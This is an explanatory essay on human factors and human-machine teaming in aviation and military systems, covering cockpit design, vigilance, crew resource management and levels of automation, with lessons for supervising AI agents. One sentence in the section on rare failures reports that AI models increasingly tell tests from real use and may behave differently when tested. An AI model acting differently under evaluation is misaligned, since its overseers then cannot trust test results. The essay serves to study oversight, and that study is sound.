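# Human-machine teaming and human factors in military systems and aviation, and what they teach AI development

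## What happens when people and automatic systems share a dangerous task

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act with equipment, and the design of equipment to suit them. Human-machine teaming is the part of this field that designs how people and automatic systems share a task, so that each can monitor, predict and redirect the other's work. Aviation and the armed forces have the longest record in both, because they put automatic systems into dangerous work early and then had to explain the accidents. AI developers now face a similar problem, because software does most of a task and a person is supposed to notice when it goes wrong.

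### A stuck fuel gauge

In an invented case, a coastguard operator at a ground station watches an uncrewed aircraft search a stretch of sea. The aircraft takes off at ten in the evening with six hours of fuel. Software flies the search pattern and calculates from the fuel gauge when to turn for home. The operator has done this on three hundred nights and has never had to step in.

At one in the morning the float in the fuel tank sticks, and the gauge stays at half full as the search continues. A second page of the display shows how much fuel the engine has burned, which doesn't match the gauge, but the main page is green and the operator doesn't switch pages. At ten to four an alarm sounds, with about ten minutes of fuel left. The operator orders the aircraft to a landing strip eight minutes away, but it doesn't respond because a short loss of the radio link has put the software into a holding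 mode that accepts no new route. The operator takes four minutes to find this out, by which time there is too little fuel to reach the strip, and the aircraft comes down in the sea.

The operator's job was *supervisory control*, which means setting goals for an automatic system, watching it and stepping in when needed. The operator was *on the loop*, which means that the system acts unless a person stops it. If the software had waited for approval before each new leg of the search, the operator would have been *in the loop*. Both are positions on a scale of *levels of automation*, which runs from full human control to a machine that decides and acts alone. The car industry's scale has six levels, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. NASA's has eight, and *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper on uncrewed naval vessels, labels each by whether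 the person is in, on or out of the loop. A person on the loop may have less control than the term suggests. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of the US scientific academies wrote for the Air Force, applies the term to operations too fast or too large to follow by hand, where nobody expects a person to step in before the error. The person can only switch the system off or change its settings afterwards.

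Some of the trouble began well before the alarm. The operator had been watching for almost six hours, and people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. After three hundred quiet nights, the operator had also developed *automation complacency*, which means checking an automatic system less because it has been reliable. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice, or its silence, despite available evidence that it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, such as the operator's, where a person does nothing because no alert came, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Their example of the bias in a whole institution is the British Post Office, which trusted a faulty accounting system against substantial evidence and wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters.

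*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next, three levels that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988. The operator failed at the first, perception, because the figure that mattered was on a page nobody had opened. The operator also lacked *trust calibration*, which means matching reliance on a system to how reliable it is in the case at hand. Judging the particular case is the hard part, and the operator's trust was right on three hundred nights and wrong on one. When the alarm did sound, the operator faced the *out-of-the-loop problem*, the difficulty of taking over a task that a machine has been doing. The operator also experienced *mode confusion*, which means believing that an automatic system is in one operating state when it is in another.

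Most of the remedies are work for organisations. *Crew resource management* trains crews to share information, divide work and challenge one another's errors. A second person on shift might have asked why the fuel was lasting so well. *Human-systems integration* is the military procurement discipline that treats operators, training, workload and safety as design requirements, so that somebody asks about the second display page before the service buys the aircraft. *Certification* is the process by which a regulator approves an aircraft or system before anyone may use it.

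An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with limited human direction. Agents often stop to ask permission, and after many harmless requests, people can get into the habit of accepting them without examining them. This habit, called *approval fatigue*, is similar to the coastguard operator's problem, except that the person must also respond to each request.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

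The coastguard software followed written rules. One rule was, in effect, to continue the search while the gauge showed more fuel than the trip home needed, and a reviewer could have read it and asked what happens if the gauge sticks. A learned system has no such rule to read, because its developers choose data and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs score well. As a result, according to the National Academies, people cannot easily inspect the features and logic that such a system uses, and it may do badly in situations that its training data did not cover, which the committee calls brittleness.

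The committee's 2022 list of AI's weaknesses is now dated, since it included natural language among the things that many AI programs struggled with. AI's abilities are still uneven, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a system that succeeds at a hard task will manage an easier one, as they reasonably could with a human colleague. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that people working with AI agents also cannot be sure which course of action an agent will take, what its outputs are based on, or whether its objectives will stay the same, so they have to keep checking as the plan unfolds rather than rely on approving a single output.

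Rule-based software is still not transparent. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, that software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start and show only when a particular input arrives. An engineer can test a steel beam under excess load and then be confident that it will hold a normal one. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), software offers no such margin because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and there is no single stress that a tester could increase. Learned systems are also software and have the same problem.

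### Failures too rare to count

Most products improve because customers complain about failures and engineers fix them in the next version. That method doesn't work where one failure kills people, or where failures are too rare to learn from.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, sets a limit on the probability of each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. The limit is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. It dates from the 1960s, when British regulators working on Concorde took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one in ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically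 and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. Meeting this limit is not sufficient, because FAA rules also require that no single failure lead to catastrophe.

To be 95 per cent confident that a system's failure rate is no worse than r per hour, testers need it to run for about 3/r hours without a failure. This assumes a constant average failure rate, so that a system with rate r has a chance of e^(−rt) of running for t hours without failing. The run must be long enough that such a system would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it, and setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt of about 3. The table applies this to the FAA's three most serious classes of failure.

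| Failure condition | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour, roughly | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying day and night | 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

By the same rule, after three hundred nights without trouble, the coastguard operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the system fails on fewer than about one night in a hundred.

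Other calculations lead to much the same answer. Butler and Finelli took a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that testers should expect to wait ten billion hours for the first failure. That is 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer with no initial opinion should expect from a system that has run for t hours without failure. The chance that it survives a further s hours is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand and about one chance in a thousand of a further million, while an even chance of a further billion requires a billion failure-free hours first.

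Fixing faults as they turn up does not make the method work, because the frequent faults turn up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

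Self-driving cars have an easier safety target, but showing that they meet it is still hard. RAND, a US research institute, took the safety of human drivers as its benchmark in 2016. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering magazine's account of the work, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it matches a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so a large fleet in service would soon cover that distance, but the public would be sharing the road with it before its safety had been shown.

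A fair objection to all these calculations is that they treat the machine as a black box about which nothing is known. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, raises this objection to RAND's version. It argues that nobody would build such a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior evidence counts but doubt that it counts for enough. If a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects and nothing else is known, they put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve. In 2011 they acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now about the simulator and the method of judging whether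 its results were right. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to every system.

The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, so aviation also relies on other kinds of evidence. Before approval, manufacturers analyse how each failure could arise and what it would do, back the analysis where necessary with ground, flight or simulator tests, and apply stricter development methods where a malfunction would do more harm. When accidents still happen, investigators try to learn as much as possible from each one. Tests are harder to rely on for learned systems, because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. Unlike a flight computer's behaviour in a simulator, a model's behaviour in a test may therefore be a response to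 being tested.

### The weakening safeguard

Designers keep a person beside the machine because nobody can show that it will never fail. That person is part of the safety case. When manufacturers show the FAA that a design complies, they may count on the crew's response to a failure, but they should then verify that response. Yet as the machine improves, the person gets less practice and has less reason to monitor it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this among the "ironies of automation" in 1983, and Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls it the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

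Suppose, as a made-up example, that a machine errs once every 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine errors in ten, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable, and the supervisor, with so little to catch, catches only half of its errors. Now one gets through every 20,000 hours. The tenfold improvement in the machine only halves the rate at which errors get through, because the supervisor is five times as likely to miss each one.

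Even this arithmetic is optimistic, because it treats the person as an independent check, but the coastguard operator and software were reading the same gauge. The National Academies note that people overseeing an automated adviser are more likely to make an error when the adviser has just made it. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software. When separate teams write two versions of a program so that one can back up the other, both versions still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

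Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. Kahn and colleagues recount that Tesla's then president tried it in 2016 and wrote that he got so comfortable he missed exits while busy with emails and calls. The first fatal US crash involving the system happened weeks later. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts when the car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 involving deaths in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Four months later, the regulator opened an investigation into the update.

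Designers have dealt with the dilemma in three broad ways, often in combination. They can support the person with displays, alarms, training and colleagues that make a failure easier to notice and a takeover easier to manage. For the coastguard, this might mean one screen that shows the gauge reading beside the fuel burned and always displays the operating mode. They can limit the machine by confining it to conditions in which its behaviour is well understood, or by making it wait for consent. The coastguard's software, for example, could not search past a fixed hour unless the operator agreed. Or they can remove the person from the task, as in the top two levels of the car industry's scale, which never require a human to intervene. The aircraft would then compare its fuel figures and turn for home by itself, with nobody on the night watch.

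## The 1940s and 1950s: redesigning the cockpit instead of blaming the pilot

Before human factors existed as a field, most people believed that training, professionalism, motivation and strength of character would prevent mistakes, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025). Air forces therefore held engineers responsible for broken parts, and held the officers who selected and trained pilots responsible for pilots' errors. A postwar newspaper item, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, reported that the US air force had lost more than half as many pilots in training accidents as in combat.

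Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, recalls that most psychologists in the British and American services selected and trained aviators. Until the end of the war, Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis was the only psychologist among the engineers at Wright Field in Ohio, where the US Army developed its aircraft.

### Look-alike levers

In 1943 the Army asked Chapanis why crews of P-47 fighters and B-17 and B-25 bombers so often raised the wheels after landing. They meant to raise the flaps, the wing panels that add lift at low speed. Chapanis saw that the two controls sat side by side and were usually identical switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47 transport, where the controls were apart and worked differently, copilots never made the mistake. If carelessness had been the cause, C-47 crews should have made it too.

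Chapanis's remedy was *shape coding*, which gives each control a shape recognisable by touch. Mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel lever and a wedge to the end of the flap lever. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft stopped making the error, and *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) reports that it virtually disappeared in the B-17. Neither source gives accident counts, and Roscoe relied largely on memory and letters, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Manufacturers worldwide adopted the two shapes after the war.

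Differences between aircraft caused similar mistakes. Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a Pan American copilot at Shannon, in Ireland, who had flown many hours in the DC-4. As a Constellation taxied in, the copilot was told to raise its flaps and pulled the lever located where the DC-4 has its flap control. On the Constellation, that lever controlled the landing gear, and the aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway.

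### 460 errors with controls, 270 with instruments

Wright Field set up a Psychology Branch in August 1945 under Paul Fitts. That December, Fitts and Captain Richard Jones began asking pilots to describe in detail an error they had made, or had watched someone else make, with a cockpit control. They used individual and group interviews and written reports, and accepted only factual accounts of real flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) printed their breakdown of the 460 errors they collected.

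| Type of error | What the pilot did | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Used the wrong control, or could not identify the right one | 229 | 50% |
| Adjustment | Moved a control too slowly, too fast, to the wrong position or in the wrong order | 83 | 18% |
| Forgetting | Failed to check, unlock or use a control in time | 83 | 18% |
| Reversal | Moved a control the wrong way | 27 | 6% |
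| Unintentional activation | Operated a control without noticing | 24 | 5% |
| Unable to reach | Could not reach a control, or had to look down into the cockpit to grasp it | 14 | 3% |

Pilots confused the flap and wheel controls in 72 of the accounts. In another 89 they mixed up the engine levers: the throttles, the propeller controls and the mixture controls, which set the ratio of fuel to air. The order of these levers varied by aircraft. From left to right, it was throttles, propellers, mixture in the B-25; propellers, throttles, mixture in the C-47; and mixture, throttles, propellers in the C-82. One pilot who was used to the B-25 needed more power while landing a C-47, reached for the left-hand levers and moved the propeller controls. The engines sounded as if power was increasing, but the pilot still had enough height to correct the mistake. Fitts and Jones estimated that a lack of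 uniformity contributed to more than half of all the errors. They also suspected that pilots with thousands of hours in older aircraft were more likely than novices to make such mistakes in a new one.

On a first combat mission in Burma, a P-47 pilot switched fuel tanks late, after the engine had faltered, and the engine then stopped. The aircraft hit a river bank and the pilot drowned. The fuel switch was later found halfway between the two tanks, where it supplied too little fuel from either. The official finding was "100 percent pilot error", but the airman who reported the case to Fitts and Jones doubted that the pilot was wholly to blame. A switch that could not rest between two tanks would have made the error impossible.

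For their second study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Aero Medical Laboratory, 1947), Fitts and Jones collected accounts of 270 errors in reading instruments and understanding signals. Interviewers recorded fifty pilots individually on magnetic wire and met fifty more in groups. Pilots also returned 524 printed forms, of which 187 described a usable error. All the reports were anonymous. The first pilot made the error in 125 of the cases, so inexperience was not the main explanation.

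The most common single error, reported in 36 accounts, was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The instrument had to show heights up to about 40,000 feet in steps of 20 feet, or 2,000 readings on a dial less than three inches across, so its makers used three pointers. Pilots misread the one that showed thousands, and usually thought they were higher than they were. In 17 per cent of the accounts, pilots read an instrument backwards and made the problem worse, for example by steepening a turn they meant to level out. In 9 per cent, they trusted an instrument that had failed, as the coastguard operator trusted the fuel gauge.

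Fitts and Jones proposed the same arrangement of controls in every aircraft, and distinctive shapes for all knobs that pilots grasp quickly or without looking. The Army's design handbook already required the flap lever in new aircraft to be above the wheel lever and at least twelve inches away. Fitts and Jones also wanted a warning light inside each feathering button. Feathering turns the propeller blades of a dead engine edge-on to the wind to reduce drag, and pilots in a hurry sometimes feathered the good engine by mistake. Designers who found automatic operation difficult had tended to "let the pilot do it", so Fitts and Jones wanted tasks such as lowering the wheels to take one movement instead of several. They had no ready replacement for the altimeter and asked for experiments on several designs, including a moving tape and a numerical counter.

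This method counts only errors that someone noticed, survived or witnessed, and chose to describe. It gives no error rate per flight. Fitts and Jones noted that pilots might have reported fewer instrument errors because such errors often go unnoticed. They also assumed from the start that design caused many accidents, and did not test this by comparing accident rates before and after a design change. The better evidence for their assumption is that so many pilots confused the same few controls.

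Investigators still usually blamed accidents on pilot error. According to *Human Factors That Cause Aircraft Accidents* (1956), human factors caused 67 per cent of the US Air Force's 1955 accidents for which investigators had determined a cause, and pilot error was the largest part. That figure is compatible with Fitts and Jones's work because it counts mistakes by who made them, without explaining why they were easy to make. Fitts and Jones's error categories also proved useful outside aviation. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied them to drivers and computer users, and found that the categories for controls carried over better than those for instruments.

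### Two hours watching a clock

Some military jobs consisted mainly of waiting for something to happen, and better levers could not help the people doing them. During the war, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

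Mackworth built a simple substitute for the radar screen. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to report the jump. Shalev gives twelve jumps in twenty minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve in half an hour. The full watch lasted two hours.

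Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the remaining three half-hours. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first fifteen minutes.

Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in vigilance. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Waiting for a telephone message made some volunteers perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft supposedly about to enter a danger zone, where they should expect more signals. This made no difference, so knowing that a period mattered did not keep people alert through it. Telling volunteers how well they were doing did help, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review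 of 75 years of this research.

### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher who misses a signal may not have perceived it, or may have seen something doubtful and decided not to report it. In the early 1960s, psychologists studying vigilance began to use *signal detection theory* to separate these two causes by counting false alarms as well as hits.

The theory assumes that each event gives the watcher some amount of evidence for a signal. Real signals give more on average, but both kinds of event vary, so their bell curves overlap. The watcher reports every event whose evidence passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

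d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a watcher first reports 80 per cent of signals and 10 per cent of non-signals. Then d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Later the watcher reports 60 per cent of signals and 4 per cent of non-signals, and d′ is 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2.0. The curves are almost as far apart as before, but the threshold has risen from 1.28 to 1.75 standard deviations above the average non-signal. That rise alone would have cut hits from 80 to about 65 per cent, so most of the drop to 60 per cent comes from the watcher's greater reluctance to report rather than a poorer ability to detect signals.

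This reluctance to report can be reasonable. If only 10 events in 1,000 are real signals, the watcher at first catches 8 of them but makes 99 false reports, and later catches 6 and makes about 40 false reports. The National Academies suggest that watchers may become stricter because they learn how rare signals are. A clearer display helps someone who cannot see the signal, but someone who is reluctant to report may need a lower penalty for false alarms.

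Researchers still disagree about how often sensitivity falls. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found falling sensitivity. Raja Parasuraman proposed in the late 1970s that sensitivity falls when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each with a remembered standard. In a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many that didn't fit Parasuraman's description.

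*The vigilance decrement* gives two reasons for caution. Many experiments produced so few false alarms that d′ is hard to estimate, and watchers may stop paying attention for a while. Suppose the watcher in the example keeps the original sensitivity and threshold but looks away for a quarter of the time. Hits fall to 60 per cent and false alarms to 7.5 per cent, which gives a d′ of 1.7. The calculation shows a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed while the person is looking. Anyone measuring a decline in detection among people who approve AI agents' actions has the same difficulty.

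### Dividing the work

If people are poor at long watches, designers need a way to decide which tasks to give them. In 1951 Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and reasoning deductively, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and doing many things at once. Designers could break a job into functions and assign each to whichever did it better. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* notes that this left people most of the difficult thinking, including finding patterns in noisy data, and calls for a new list that takes account of AI. The table shows where the human entries on Fitts's list stand now.

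| What people did better in 1951 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Overtaken, mostly by instruments that predate modern AI |
| Perceiving patterns | Overtaken in many recognition tasks, less reliably in unfamiliar conditions |
| Storing large amounts of information and recalling what is relevant | Overtaken in quantity and speed, though AI models sometimes produce false facts |
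| Reasoning from particular cases to general rules | Overtaken in parts of mathematics and science |
| Improvising | Partly overtaken, since AI agents can change their plans but do so unevenly |
| Exercising judgement | Not settled, and people remain responsible for the result |

The machine entries have changed too. Conventional software performs a routine task the same way every time, but an AI model may give different answers to the same request or get a simple deduction wrong.

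Later critics made a more basic objection, which better entries would not answer. They argued that moving a task from person to machine can change the rest of the job, and that the list does not account for this because it treats tasks as fixed. If a computer takes over the search for submarines because it does not tire, the radar observer has two new tasks, which are watching the computer for failures that may be much rarer than submarines and taking over the search when one occurs. The National Academies describe the same change across industry, where automation turned active controllers into supervisors and the old vigilance problems came back whenever a system malfunctioned. Roscoe describes a different division, in which the machine monitors the person because people are poor watchkeepers. He writes that this once radical idea later became a cornerstone of system design.

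## The 1970s and 1980s: crews, supervisors and the ironies of automation

Fitts and Jones had mostly studied one pilot using one control or instrument. By the 1970s a large airliner had a crew of three and an autopilot that could fly for hours. Some of the worst accidents happened in aircraft that were still flyable. Researchers began to study how crew members work together and what is left for them to do when a machine does the flying.

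### Two crews that had the information

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the runway at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, with low cloud blowing across it. The KLM aircraft stood at one end, and the Pan American aircraft was still taxiing towards it when the KLM captain began to take off without permission. The collision killed 583 people.

The controller had given KLM a route to fly after take-off, which is not permission to take off. The controller then told KLM to stand by, but Pan American radioed at the same moment to say it was still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered with each other. The next exchange, in which Pan American promised to report when it was clear, was audible in the KLM cockpit. In the transcript from NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, the KLM flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems, asks twice whether Pan American is clear of the runway.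 The captain answers, "Oh, yes." The two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) lists that reply among the captain's four basic errors. The captain was also under pressure because worsening weather and strict Dutch limits on working hours threatened to strand the flight. NOVA suggests that his seniority may have kept the others from asking again, though a recording cannot confirm a motive. Less than a minute earlier, the co-pilot had corrected the captain by stating that they had no clearance. The engineer only asked a question, which the captain dismissed in two words.

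On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 lowered the wheels to land at Portland, Oregon. They felt a thump, and a light that should have confirmed the wheels were locked stayed off. They circled for about an hour, checking the wheels and preparing the passengers for a rough landing. The DC-8 then ran out of fuel and crashed six miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people aboard.

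The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, calculated the fuel use in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The aircraft started circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for an hour. At 17:49 the crew read 5,000 pounds on the gauges, enough for about 23 minutes. The captain still planned to land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds left, but the aircraft would have had closer to 1,500 by then.

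The first officer asked about the fuel several times, and the engineer warned that another fifteen minutes would leave them low. But they gave the amount in pounds, and nobody worked out when the engines would stop. When the first officer reported that an engine was failing, the captain asked why. The NTSB blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel or responding to these remarks, and the other two for not understanding the danger or not making it clear. Nobody was specifically assigned to watch the fuel. The NTSB wanted airlines to train all cockpit and cabin crew in assertiveness.

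### What crew resource management trains

Flying's *A Watershed Event* describes the Portland crash as pivotal in the spread of crew resource management. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started the first full airline programme soon afterwards.

The training teaches captains to use the briefing before departure to explain the plan and ask the others to speak up if anything looks wrong. When something fails, the captain decides who will fly and who will deal with the fault. Under this approach, one pilot at Portland would have flown the aircraft and watched the fuel while the others worked on the wheels. Crew members learn to report what a fact means as well as the fact itself, for example by adding "we run out at twelve minutes past six" to "five thousand pounds". The captain also sets a time to turn for the runway, whether or not the cabin is ready.

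Junior crew members also practise challenging the captain in a way that is hard to ignore. They address the captain by name, say they are worried, describe the problem, propose an action and ask whether the captain agrees. If the captain does not respond and the danger is immediate, the co-pilot may have to take control. Crews rehearse this on complete flights in a simulator, then review what each person said and did.

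Most of the evidence for the training concerns behaviour rather than accidents. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 studies and found that trainees generally liked the courses and often changed their attitudes and behaviour, but it could not establish whether flying had become safer. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

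Fatal accidents are too rare for an airline to compare the records of trained and untrained crews, and airlines also introduced better aircraft and warning systems over the same years. Supporters of the training often cite a United DC-10 that lost all hydraulic power in 1989, which disabled its normal flight controls. The crew and an off-duty instructor steered with the engines to Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing. The captain, Al Haynes, credited the training, but nobody knows how an untrained crew would have done. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reported that a small number of pilots rejected the training and that its effect on attitudes faded over time.

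### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Training helps a crew use what its own members know, but a warning may also need to reach crews at other airlines. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

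The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, has received the reports since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file them. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and remove anything that could identify that person. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and put the anonymous accounts in a public database.

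The FAA cannot use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person broke the rule unintentionally and filed a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or doubts about competence, or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

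The reports are good at revealing hazards and how people encountered them. If pilots describe a hundred separate misreadings of the same chart, at least a hundred happened. But like Fitts and Jones's interviews, the reports miss errors that nobody noticed and cannot give an error rate. The number of reports may rise only because more people have heard of the system. The waiver also encourages pilots to report the violations that the FAA is most likely to have noticed, such as leaving an assigned altitude.

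### Ten levels between person and computer

While airlines were working on crews, engineers building remotely operated machines needed a way to describe how a person and a computer might share control. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and proposed a ten-level scale for this. The table applies the scale to an airliner that has to divert to another airport.

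| Level | What the computer does | Choosing another airport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew study charts and weather reports |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every airport in range |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows three with suitable runways and weather |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends Shannon |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The aircraft turns for Shannon when the captain accepts |
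| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It turns after 30 seconds unless the captain cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It turns and then notifies the crew |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The crew find out if they query the course |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the person | The crew may or may not get a message |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The crew have no say |

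Going from level 5 to level 6 moves the captain from "in the loop" to "on the loop". If the captain is busy with a sick passenger for those 30 seconds, the aircraft stays on its old course at level 5 but diverts to Shannon at level 6.

*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank meant their ten-level scale to counter the popular belief that a system was either automated or not, and never intended it as design guidance. The scale treats a job as one decision, although a computer may gather the weather data while leaving the choice of airport entirely to the crew. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) notes that later researchers applied the ten levels separately to perception, cognition and action. Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing human control and computer control at opposite ends of one scale, and argues that designers should aim for a high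 degree of both.

### Wiener and Curry's warnings about the cockpit

Cheap microprocessors soon made many of these arrangements possible in airliners. Airlines had strong reasons to buy them, since a 3 per cent cut in fuel use could have raised one US carrier's profits by 23 per cent. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked which cockpit tasks should be automated, now that most of them could be. They suspected that adding more automation might no longer make flying safer.

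One of their cases involved the mistake that had worried Fitts and Jones, feathering the propeller of the good engine. Makers of some twin-engined aircraft had fitted a device that detected a loss of power and feathered the correct propeller automatically. In 1979, just after a Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles, a broken hose caused the device to feather the propeller of a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, which was also healthy, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

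In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were trying to fix a landing-gear light when the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft descended slowly into the ground on a clear night. An altitude alert had sounded, but nobody reacted. Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots tended to fail "gracefully", so that the crew noticed nothing until the aircraft was far off course.

Adding more alarms could create new problems. The Boeing 747 already had 455 warnings and alerts, and one fault could set off many of them. False alarms were also dangerous. In Denver, a DC-9 crew abandoned a take-off at about 150 knots because of a false stall warning, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

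Wiener and Curry also worried that automation would cause pilots to lose skills. They knew of no accident that investigators had attributed to this, but one training manager had doubled part of the command training for co-pilots moving from the highly automated L-1011 to the older Boeing 707. They suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the worst kind, because it could seem dependable while still failing fairly often. Researchers did not properly measure the complacency such equipment could cause until the 1990s.

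Wiener and Curry drew on accidents, incidents and interviews, which cannot show whether automation causes more accidents than it prevents. As a strong example of automation preventing accidents, they noted that terrain collisions had fallen dramatically since 1974, when Congress required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are dangerously close to the ground. That device monitors the pilot's flying, whereas an autopilot flies and leaves the pilot to monitor it. They treated automatic monitoring and automatic flying as separate choices, and associated boredom and eroding skill with the latter. They wanted systems whose workings crews could easily interpret, and training that exposed crews to every kind of alert and many combinations.

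### Bainbridge's argument

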